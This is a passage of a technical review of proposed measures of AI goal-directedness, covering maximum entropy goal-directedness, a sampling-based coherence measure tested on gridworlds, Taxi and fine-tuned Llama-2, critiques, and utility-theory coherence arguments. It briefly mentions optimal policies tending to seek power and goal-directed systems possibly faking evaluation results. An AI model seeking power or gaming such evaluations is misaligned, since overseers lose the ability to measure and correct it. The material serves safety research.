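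For the mouse, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the ideal agent goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The best prediction for a mouse that does so 80% of the time is 0.8, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, which is what each move saved in the message about its behaviour. (In the paper's notation, the best-fitting policy carries the label 0.8 where the definition calls for its expected utility. The expected utility is 0.6, and 0.8 is the probability of reaching the cheese.)

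| Mouse | Share of the way from random to optimal | Best β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Towards it 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Towards it 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Random, or always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Towards it 20% of the time | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always away from the cheese | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

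The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 28% of the maximum, although its success rate is 60% of the way from random to optimal. Weak tendencies score very low because knowing about them barely improves predictions.

Fitting β keeps the measure from depending on the scale of the utility function, since doubling the utilities just halves the best β. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the result would depend on the scale if the utility function were put straight into Ziebart's formula with β fixed at 1, which would be simpler. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so doubling the utilities makes the same mouse look more goal-directed. For a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, the figure drops from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing, because the formula now assigns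 a probability close to 1 to getting the cheese.

### Computing the score

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of an action includes what it makes possible later. Soft value iteration computes these values backwards from the last step. At the last step *n*, the value of an action is its expected utility:

Q_n(s, a) = E[U_n].

At each earlier step *t*, it is

Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ],

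where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. For positive β, the logarithm is a softened maximum. It is a little higher than the value of the best next action, and exceeds it by more when several actions are nearly as good. The ideal agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q).

The algorithm for a known utility function repeats four steps:

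1. Run soft value iteration with the current β.
2. Convert the values into a policy.
3. Subtract that policy's expected utility from the system's actual expected utility.
4. Change β by this difference times a step size.

The difference in step 3 is the gradient, the rate at which predictive accuracy improves as β increases. If the system does better than predicted, β goes up. For the mouse, the predicted expected utility at β = 0 is 0, but the actual figure is 0.6. With a step size of 1, β moves to 0.6, where the prediction is 0.54, and then to 0.66, where it is 0.58. It settles at 0.69, where the prediction matches the actual 0.6. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. For a perfect mouse, β grows forever, but the score still converges to 0.69.

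The gradient depends on the system only through the system's expected utility, and at β = 0 the gain is zero for every system. Two systems with the same expected utility must therefore have the same MEG. A mouse that always finds the cheese on the left, but only 60% of the time on the right, averages 80% and scores 0.19, even though an observer who knew its habits could predict it much better than that. For a known goal and a fixed environment, MEG ranks all better-than-random policies by expected utility, just as a simple average of their results would, but it changes the spacing between them and doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function.

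MEG adds more when the goal is unknown. The observer then chooses a whole class of utility functions with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network, and MEG is the highest score that any of them achieves. The algorithm adjusts θ along with β, using the gradient

E_π[∇U] − E_{π_β}[∇U],

where ∇U is the change in utility from a small change in θ. In effect, it raises the utility of states that the system visits more often than predicted and lowers the utility of states that it visits less often. (The printed pseudocode computes the new θ from β, which is evidently a slip for the old θ.) With a neural network there may be several peaks, so the algorithm gives only a lower bound. A low result may mean that the system has no goal in the class, or that the search missed it.

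Computing MEG requires comparing the system with soft-optimal policies. Recordings provide enough information about the system, but the observer also has to run the soft-optimal policies in the same environment to see how well they do.

### What follows from the definition

MacDermott and colleagues prove four results about the measure.

Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. Multiplying by −1 turns a function that rewards cheese into one that punishes it, so a mouse that always avoids cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is accidental, and a system that fails consistently is not failing by accident. They also suggest giving the score a minus sign whenever the system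 does worse than random. The signed version seems better for questions about one particular goal, because a safety evaluator will want to know whether a system protects a server or attacks it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which shares an author with the MEG paper, uses a different measure that is negative for worse-than-random performance.

The second result is that MEG is 0 for a random policy and at most the sum of log *n* over all decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, as an amount of evidence should. It also grows with the number of actions. If the mouse had four directions to choose from, only one of them towards the cheese, and spread its errors evenly over the other three, the same 80% success rate would give it a MEG of 0.67 nats instead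 of 0.19. Raw MEG scores therefore can't be compared across tasks. Ties between equally good actions lower the score. If two of the four directions led to cheese, a mouse that always reached it would score log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, half the maximum of 1.39.

Third, a system scores zero for any goal that it can't influence. If nothing the system does affects utility, all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random of them chooses actions uniformly at random. The family then contains only this policy, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

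The last result is about intermediate goals. Suppose a system's actions affect some outcome T only by way of S, so that anyone who knows S learns nothing more about T from the actions. Then MEG for S is at least as high as MEG for T, when the observer allows every utility function over each. The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S, by giving each value of S the average utility of what follows from it:

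U_S(s) = Σ P(T = t | S = s) × U_T(t).

Every policy has the same expected utility under the functions T and S, so every ideal agent for T is also ideal for S. If a mouse wants a full stomach and can fill it only by getting the cheese, it looks at least as directed towards cheese as towards a full stomach.

The theorem's condition fails for someone who carries an umbrella open in the rain and closed in the sun to stay comfortable, because the weather also affects comfort directly. If it rains half the time, this person scores 0.69 for comfort and 0 for having the umbrella open. When the condition holds, evaluators don't have to wait for a distant outcome to find evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow, but this is true only if "tomorrow" covers everything through which the agent's actions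 could affect next week. The theorem also means that MEG on its own can't establish how far ahead a system looks, although people expect a measure of goal-directedness to track far-sightedness.

### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square above where its move would have taken it. The goal square gives a reward of +10, the cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1. For the unknown-goal version, they represented the class of utility functions with a small neural network that assigned a utility to each state. The experiments ran on a laptop.

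In one experiment the agent followed the optimal policy but took a random action with probability ε.

| ε | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG with unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both columns fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, which is a basic requirement for any measure of goal-directedness. The tiny rise at the end of the middle column may be numerical error, or the policy may do slightly worse than random there, which would raise its MEG score.

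The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier, by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG with unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal region is wider, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The known-goal score falls by about half as the region widens, though it rises a little at the last step. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does.

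That result is sensible for the *amount* of goal-directedness, but it shows that the search can misidentify the goal itself, since the optimal policies came from the wide reward and the search preferred a narrower one. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, similarly notes that a measure of this kind certifies that behaviour comes close to maximising some utility function, but not that this function is the agent's own. The paper's argument needs only the first of these claims, which is the weaker one.

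The two tables together show a problem that MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss. The optimal policy with a single goal square is the case ε = 0, and it scores 37.8 for the environment's reward. At ε = 0.1 the score is 2.4. If both experiments used the same settings, one random action in ten lowers the score by 94%. This is probably because of the cliff. A soft-optimal agent makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, but an agent that errs at a fixed rate is as likely to step off the edge as to step sideways. For a known goal, the score depends only on expected utility, and a few steps off the edge reduce the agent's expected utility to that of a far more aimless soft-optimal agent. The unknown-goal score drops much less, to 26.1, presumably because the search can find a utility function under which the stray steps do little harm. The drop in the known-goal score is a worry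 when measuring language models, which may work steadily towards a result for a hundred steps and then ruin it with one careless action.

The first row of the second table also illustrates that the search gives only a lower bound. It found an unknown-goal score of 34.3, but the best score should be at least 37.8, because the network should easily be able to represent a reward over 40 squares.

### The choice of variables

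MEG does not penalise complicated utility functions. It guards against the trivial-utility problem by restricting what utility may depend on. In CliffWorld, utility could depend only on the agent's position. An observer could equally choose whether the mouse gets the cheese, or the balance of a bank account. Without such a restriction, any deterministic policy would get the maximum score. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves a general version of this fact, namely that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the uniquely best one for some combination of an environment and a condition for success.

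A language model's actions are the words it writes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very insightful. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question would get the highest possible score, even if its answers were gibberish. The observer has to choose variables outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a user changes their mind, and the result depends on that choice. If the model is strongly directed at something the observer didn't think of measuring, the score will be misleadingly low.

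MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables for any agent that takes its goal as part of its input, which covers nearly everything people use language models for. For example, a mouse might be trained to fetch the cheese when a bell rings and to avoid it otherwise, with the bell ringing half the time. Measured on cheese alone, this mouse scores 0, since it gets the cheese as often as a random mouse. If the variables include the bell, it scores 0.69.

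It isn't clear how well restricting the variables works when the class of utility functions over them is large. All the policies in the CliffWorld experiments were optimal for some reward, with or without noise. The experiments didn't include a deterministic but pointless policy, such as a table with one randomly chosen action for each square. An agent following such a table would probably end up cycling through a few squares, and a utility function that rewards those squares would predict a good part of its behaviour.

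The baseline makes this worse, because MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with mechanical rules. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 if the variable is the side where it ends up, even though "it goes left" explains its behaviour just as well as "it wants to be on the left". A high MEG score shows only that a system's behaviour has a consistent effect on the chosen variables, which is also true of many simple mechanisms.

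The score also depends on which situations come up. Suppose two mice always go for the cheese when in the kitchen and wander at random when in the cellar. They differ only in which room they enter at the start. The first mouse enters the kitchen, the second enters the cellar, and each stays there for 100 moves. The first scores about 69 nats and the second about 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nearly identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores in this way. They suggest that intervening on the environment and watching whether the behaviour adapts might separate true goals from goals that merely fit the situations observed so far.

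### Mice without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure is objective, and they criticise MEG using three variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so a mouse that moves at random does as well as an optimal one, and the definition seems to make any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is also as good as any available to it. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

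The result about goals that a system can't influence answers the first two cases. In a grid without cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is 0. The stone has only one available action, so its maximum score is log 1, which is also 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the case of the stone. But they reply that without cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours would be equally goal-directed, and a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

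Their equal scores would be zero, though, which on this scale means that the goal doesn't help predict anything. The objection does succeed against a cruder measure, the share of moves that are optimal, because every mouse in the cheeseless grid would score 100%. MEG avoids this because its ideal agent chooses at random among equally good actions, so a system gets no credit for taking one of them.

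As Rajcic and Søgaard say, the answer for the black hole depends on how one formalises the problem, so the problem of choosing variables arises here too. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, all policies do equally well and the score is 0. If the model has separate outcomes for falling in from the left and from the right, some utility function will assign a higher value to one of them, and a mouse that always falls in from that side will get the maximum score for that function.

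The three cases still show that MEG can lack the power to detect a goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid, and would run to cheese if there were any, scores 0 for cheese, just like a mouse that doesn't want cheese. Telling them apart requires putting cheese in the grid. MacDermott and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there are no goals.

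### Larger environments and language models

Soft value iteration goes through every state at every step, and the algorithm repeats it whenever β or θ changes. This is quick with 40 squares but impractical for text, since a model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments could write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different passages of 100 fragments. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the computation may be intractable in large settings and suggest estimating the values from samples. Related methods have worked on more than small grids. Gleave and Toyer report that successors of Ziebart's method have learned rewards from images of gridworlds and for simulated robots with continuous movements. However, with values estimated from samples, MEG becomes an approximation to a lower bound, and a low figure would be hard to interpret.

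Later researchers have cited MEG more than they have used it. There seems to be no published MEG score for a language model. *Introducing Project Telos* lists the MEG paper as one of its inspirations and announces plans to extend tests of goal-directedness to complex behaviour in language models. It prefers to discuss goals rather than reward functions, because many reward functions can fit a single goal. The project's gridworld study, by Arghal and colleagues, also cites MEG but compares the model directly with the optimal policy.

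That study would be a convenient place to try MEG. The grids are at most 15 squares wide, the model sees the whole grid, and its moves have no random effects, so soft value iteration would be quick. MEG also needs only a sample of the model's moves, not the probabilities the model assigned to them. This helps because Arghal and colleagues found that once the model has finished its written reasoning, the probability of the move it names goes to almost 1 and is a poor guide to how uncertain the model was, so they had to count how often it made each move over repeated runs. For the goal in the instructions, MEG would provide little information beyond the model's average reward, since one determines the other. The version with an unknown goal could be more informative, because it might show that the model's wrong moves lead to a particular place.

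MacDermott and colleagues would also like to apply MEG with utility functions that depend on a neural network's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. This might reveal goals about things the network represents but no observer thought to measure. But it could also bring back the trivial utility functions, because a hidden state just before the output may already contain the action the network is about to take.

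## Comparing policies drawn for a reward with policies drawn at random

A system may pursue a goal that no observer has identified, so MEG searches for the goal that best predicts the system's behaviour. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, proposed a measure that averages over goals instead. Suppose one person draws a reward function at random and works out an optimal policy for it, while another draws a policy at random. A policy's score is how many times more likely the first person is to end up with it than the second.

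The forum post calls this score coherence. Xu and Rivera renamed it goal-directedness, tried it on larger systems and presented the results at a NeurIPS workshop later in 2024. Xu, Ngo and Soto hope that developers can eventually run such a test throughout training and halt it when the score passes some limit. They argue that testing directly for good goals is confusing when a system has no goals, and that a system with goals may fake the result.

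### Three ways to draw a policy

All the policies in the basic definition are deterministic, with one fixed action for each state. Rewards attach to transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next by a particular action. The measure uses three sampling schemes:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS): pick an action at random for every state.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS): give every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then draw one of the policies that are optimal for those rewards.
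- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS): do the same, but give a random reward to only *k* randomly chosen transitions and zero to the rest.

The basic score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

USS can replace URS in the numerator. A sparse reward function has fewer entries to write down, so sparsity is an easy substitute for the simplicity priors of Orseau and colleagues and of Kosoy. A third version divides P(π | USS) by P(π | URS) to measure how much a policy looks like the product of a sparse reward in particular, rather than of any reward.

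G ranges from 0 to the number of possible policies. Its average over all policies is 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. A policy can therefore score above 1 only if another scores below 1.

### The mouse's four policies

The mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes left or right, so it has four deterministic policies, each with probability 1/4 under UPS. The table shows G under URS for three choices of what the reward may depend on.

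| Policy | Whether the mouse gets the cheese | The side where it ends up | Each situation and action separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Away from the cheese | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always left | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If reward depends only on the cheese, a randomly drawn reward is higher for cheese than for no cheese half the time and lower the other half. "Towards" and "away" then each have probability 1/2, twice their share under UPS, and the other two policies are never optimal. If each of the four combinations of situation and action has its own reward, each action is best half the time in each situation. Every policy then has probability 1/4, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

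The definition in the forum post uses separate rewards and gives no information about this mouse. Sparse rewards don't help, since left and right are still interchangeable in each situation and all four policies still score 1. As with MEG, the measure can distinguish the policies only if we restrict what the reward may depend on.

The mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time isn't in the table because its policy is random. Xu and Rivera allow for imperfect agents by first drawing a tolerance ε and then drawing a policy that falls short of the optimum by at most ε. To apply this to the mouse, one can treat ten trials as ten states, let reward depend only on the cheese, and assume the mouse has an unknown error rate, with all values equally likely.

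| Moves towards the cheese | G if the policy must be optimal | G with an unknown error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 512 | 93 |
| 8 of 10 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.37 |

Without the tolerance, two wrong turns take the score from 512 to 0. With it, the 80% mouse scores 2.1. The method of Orseau and colleagues gives the same odds in favour of "agent" when random movement is the only device. Xu and Rivera describe UPS as a rough approximation to the earlier paper's mixture of devices, and consider the mixture more elegant. The approximation has a serious drawback, since UPS does not favour simple mechanisms such as "go towards the smell". Like the earlier paper's odds, G grows as the record gets longer.

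### Policies that suit many goals

G is high for policies that are optimal for *many* reward functions, which can conflict with the ordinary idea of pursuing a goal. For example, a patient mouse is at a junction where one path leads to a burrow and the other to a corridor with doors to a kitchen, a cellar and an attic. Once the mouse enters the burrow or one of the three rooms, it stays there forever. It has two choices at the junction and three in the corridor, which makes six policies.

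If reward depends on where the mouse ends up, each of the four places is the best one with probability 1/4. Three policies enter the burrow and differ only in what the mouse would have done in the corridor, so they split the burrow's probability equally and get 1/12 each. The three policies that go through the corridor have probability 1/4 each. Under UPS every policy has probability 1/6, so the burrow policies score 0.5 and the corridor policies score 1.5.

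A mouse that wants only its burrow, and goes straight there every time, scores half as much as the average random policy. Xu and Rivera defend the emphasis on many reward functions by saying that a goal-directed policy should generalise across states and tasks. But the corridor mouse scores higher because more goals happen to lie in the direction it goes. Its policy is as fixed as the burrow mouse's, and nothing about it shows that the mouse would adapt if the kitchen were locked.

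This preference comes from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that in MDPs with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power. They define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ],

where R(s) is the reward in state *s*, V\*(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent can expect from there, and E averages over random reward functions. The discount rate γ sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With rewards between −1 and 1, the burrow has a power of 0, the average reward of a single place. The corridor has a power of 0.5, the average of the best of three. A policy that keeps options open is thus more likely to be optimal for a randomly chosen goal, and has a higher G.

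This may be useful to detect for AI safety, since gathering power is one of the behaviours people fear. But it is different from goal-directedness, because a system that stubbornly pursued an unusual goal would still score low if that goal required giving up options.

Xu and Rivera also argue, loosely, that short-sighted policies will have low scores, but their conclusion doesn't follow. They reason that a policy that takes an action for its immediate reward is only one of many that take the same action in that state, so its probability should be small. The other policies act differently in other states, though, and when every transition has its own random reward, there is almost always exactly one optimal policy. The cheese-seeking mouse looks only one move ahead, and it gets the highest score available when reward is restricted to the cheese.

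### Estimating the score with a classifier

Even a small MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. Hardly any random reward functions make a given policy optimal, so counting how often it is optimal is hopeless. Tiny changes in reward can also change which policies are optimal. If two routes to the same high reward are equally good, a slight bonus on one makes every policy that takes the other suboptimal.

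Xu, Ngo and Soto estimate the reverse probability instead. Flip a coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and repeat this many times. Then train a classifier to judge from a policy which scheme produced it. If its output *p* is the correct probability of URS, Bayes' rule gives

p = P(π | URS) / [ P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS) ],

because the two schemes were equally likely beforehand and the factors of one half cancel. The probability of UPS is 1 − p, which has the same denominator, so

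G(π) = p / (1 − p).

For the mouse that always seeks cheese, p = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and G = 2 as before. A classifier that can't tell the schemes apart gives p = 1/2 and G = 1.

The method takes little compute, and the classifier doesn't need the reward as an input. But the formula holds only for a perfect classifier that is given the whole policy. A classifier given only a few summary features assigns the same score to every policy with those features, whether or not any plausible goal would produce it. When the schemes are very easy to distinguish, *p* also gets so close to 0 or 1 that the ratio becomes unreliable. In that case, Xu, Ngo and Soto suggest multiplying the ratio of USS to URS by the ratio of URS to UPS.

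### Ten thousand small environments

The first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic result, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the system where it is. The number of rewarded transitions varied uniformly from one to all of them. The researchers solved half of the MDPs for an optimal policy and gave the other half random policies.

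They tried three sets of inputs to the classifier. The first was the raw policy and the map of transitions. A deterministic policy in a finite environment must eventually enter a loop, so the second set was how long the policy takes to do so from each starting state and how long the loop is. The third set, based on Turner's work, was the number of states directly reachable from the states the policy visits and whether the policy gets stuck in self-loops.

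Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and passed through states with more exits. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which just adds up weighted features.

The result about self-loops makes sense. At least one of the four actions in each state is a self-loop, so a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average. An optimal policy stays put only where repeating that step is better than any alternative it can reach. Xu and Rivera conclude that their metric is connected to properties, such as power-seeking, that people expect of goal-directed agents. The experiment supports Turner's theory about optimal policies. It is weaker evidence about goal-directedness,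 because every policy in the "goal-directed" half was included because it had been optimised, and the classifier learned what optimised policies look like in this kind of environment.

In less structured environments, policies drawn for a reward show little pattern. When each action led to a random mixture of states, the researchers drew 10,000 reward functions and solved for the optimal policy each time. The most common policy turned up between one and three times, and sparser rewards didn't change this. The result was similar but slightly weaker when each action always led to one randomly chosen state. For MDPs of the same size as before, an even distribution would produce about 48 pairs of identical policies in 10,000 draws and hardly any triples, so the result is consistent with an even distribution. It can't rule out moderate unevenness, because 10,000 draws are few compared with a million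 policies.

This is probably for the same reason that all four mice scored 1. If every action leads to much the same mixture of states, the choice barely affects the future, so the random immediate rewards determine which action is best. G can distinguish policies only when the environment links choices together, so that a reward in one state affects which action is best in another.

Sparsity made little difference even in the structured MDPs. USS and URS gave nearly the same scores, and a classifier trained to tell the two schemes apart failed. Xu, Ngo and Soto find this a little surprising, because classifiers could separate each scheme from UPS. But if the two scores are nearly equal, their ratio is close to 1 for every policy, and a classifier has almost nothing to learn. The researchers expected that seeing an effect would require a richer environment or a better classifier.

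### Suggestions from readers

In the comments on the post, one reader proposed checking whether a policy's choices are consistent with some distant goal, without sampling any rewards. Another had measured coherence by how quickly a policy settles down. With the policy fixed, the environment's transitions form a matrix, and this second reader added up the absolute values of the real parts of its eigenvalues. A lower total means more coherence. In an environment with ten states, the total is 1 for a policy that leads from every state to one state and stays there, and 10 for a policy that does nothing in every state.

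The reply was that this resembles the distance to a loop. The reader pointed out that the two measures differ for the policy that does nothing, which is in a loop from the start but never brings different starting points together. The eigenvalue measure has the advantage of detecting whether starting points converge, which is close to the older idea that a goal-directed system reaches the same outcome by different routes. But as the reader said, it suits systems whose goal is to reach and stay in a particular state or distribution of states, so it would penalise a courier who keeps making rounds.

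Xu, Ngo and Soto call their model "somewhat hacky and inelegant". They particularly doubt the uniform distributions. They also note that moving to a high-reward part of an MDP may differ from making large changes to the world, and that such changes matter more for AI risk.

### The taxi

Solving for an optimal policy is impractical in large environments, so Xu and Rivera next replaced optimal policies with trained ones. They used Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states and 6 actions, in which a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and takes them to the right place. They trained 50 policies with random rewards in every state and 50 with random rewards in 1% of states and rewards close to zero elsewhere. Each policy was trained for 10,000 episodes by Q-learning, which builds a table of each action's value in each state.

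With such extreme sparsity, a classifier could tell the two groups apart. The best classifiers reached a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing, though the researchers kept any with a loss below 0.6 for later tests. They then checked whether such classifiers, some comparing URS with UPS and others USS with URS, gave sensible ratings to policies outside the training data.

| Policies tested | What one would expect | What the classifiers gave |
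|---|---|---|
| Trained on the taxi's real reward | High goal-directedness | Strongly like URS |
| The same, with a search through possible futures before each move | Higher still | About the same, with less confidence |
| The same, with about half of the "stay put" actions replaced by moves | Lower | Even more strongly like URS |
| The same, with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi gets stuck in loops | Lower | About the same |

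The researchers also swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north where it would have driven south. The rating still didn't change. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were tracking something like how often a policy stays put. The measure fails at its purpose if it gives the same score to a working taxi and to one that circles forever.

Taxi's real reward is fairly sparse: 20 points for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for any other step. Yet the classifiers comparing sparse with dense rewards firmly grouped Taxi policies with those from dense rewards, whether they had trained for a short time or a long one. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because the taxi can collect its 20 points only once, while a policy trained on a few rewarded states can keep circling back to them, which would mean the classifiers had learned to recognise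 circling. The paper describes these tests as inconclusive and keeps them in an appendix. The results also depended on settings. For example, weaker classifiers comparing URS with UPS rated the policies with search below the ones without.

### Sparse and dense training of a language model

Pretraining corrects a language model on every token (a word or part of a word), which Xu and Rivera regard as a very dense signal. They speculate that such training could produce a capable model that understands instructions without being goal-directed, and that sparser signals might be what produces goals. A test that could distinguish such models from goal-directed ones would be valuable, especially for models that developers train by trial and error on long tasks with a reward only at the end.

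Their definition can't be applied directly to text. If each state is the text so far and each action adds a token, no state repeats and the possible texts form a tree. If the texts have a fixed length and every step has a random reward, the branches at each point are interchangeable. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal, so a fluent model and a model that writes gibberish both score exactly 1. The result is the same if the random rewards are sparse.

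They therefore moved from policies to activations, the numbers a network computes internally, and from rewards to training losses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from all the tokens in each passage (dense loss) and others from one randomly chosen token (sparse loss). They trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations which loss it had been trained with, then tested the classifier on models fine-tuned on Orca-Math, a different set of mathematics problems.

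The classifier rated the one-token models sparsest, models trained on ten tokens next, and the dense models least sparse. A classifier trained on ten-token models instead still rated the one-token models as sparser, though its training data included none. Accuracy was above 70% for the dense loss. In a tentative further test, the one-token classifier had about 66% accuracy in labelling as sparse a model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Xu and Rivera count that method as sparse because it makes one update per passage.

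So the classifier had picked up something that carries over from one dataset to another, but it is doubtful that this is a goal. The loss on one randomly chosen token is, on average, the same as the loss over all tokens, only much noisier. Both groups of models were therefore learning the same task, predicting the text. In an MDP, by contrast, a sparse reward changes *which* outcomes are worth reaching. The two groups differed in how much signal they got from each passage and how noisy it was. The simplest explanation of the result is that this difference leaves a trace in the activations. One could test this by training models on the dense loss with artificial noise, or on less data, and seeing whether the classifier labels them sparse.

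The language model results depend entirely on the version of G that compares sparse with dense rewards, in the setting furthest from the definition. In the earlier experiments, classifiers failed to learn this version in the small MDPs, where the definition applies exactly. In Taxi they learned it but generalised badly.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goal-directedness in a network's internals. They mainly argue that two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a classifier trained on some mechanisms may miss others. They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese.

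To illustrate the first point, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple classification tasks and tested whether a second classifier could tell from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This result is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera than it seems, because raw weights are much harder to compare than activations from fine-tuned copies of one model. Two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier could explain their result, though they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly. Their argument about different mechanisms is a stronger objection to extending the method from copies of Llama-2 to other models, which nobody seems to have tried.

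Xu and Rivera acknowledge most of these limits. They say that their classifiers may have fitted quirks of the fine-tuning process, and that the metric becomes more approximate as systems get more complex. They would also prefer rewards defined over human concepts instead of states. Their most serious caveat is that, outside toy examples, there is no independent record of which systems are goal-directed, so they have to label models by how they were trained. This assumes that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed systems, which is the hypothesis the measure was supposed to test.

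## Testing whether choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function

To use MEG, an observer has to propose a goal or a family of goals, and Xu and Rivera's measure draws goals at random. Other tests don't need a goal. They check only whether some utility function could account for all of a system's choices, as one could for an ideal agent's.

### Preference cycles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences between lotteries have to meet four conditions:

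- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z.
- Continuity: if it prefers x to y and y to z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the function's scale and zero point are arbitrary.

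AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example that breaks the second condition. Someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. A utility function would need U(apple) > U(pear) > U(quince) > U(apple), which is impossible. If this person starts with an apple, they will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to swap the pear for an apple. They end up with the fruit they started with and less money. Arguments that link inconsistent preferences to avoidable losses are called coherence arguments.

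The theorem doesn't show that any real system meets the conditions, or that a system that meets them does anything to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. For example, a football fan may have perfectly consistent preferences over the results of every match without playing in any of them. A complete ranking isn't strictly necessary to avoid the losses, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can remember its past trades and refuse any that would complete a losing sequence.

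The observer also has to specify what counts as an option, because of the trivial-utility problem. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly back. The customer just wanted a trip to Paris. Likewise, the three fruit trades would be reasonable for someone who enjoys trading fruit.

### Choices under a budget

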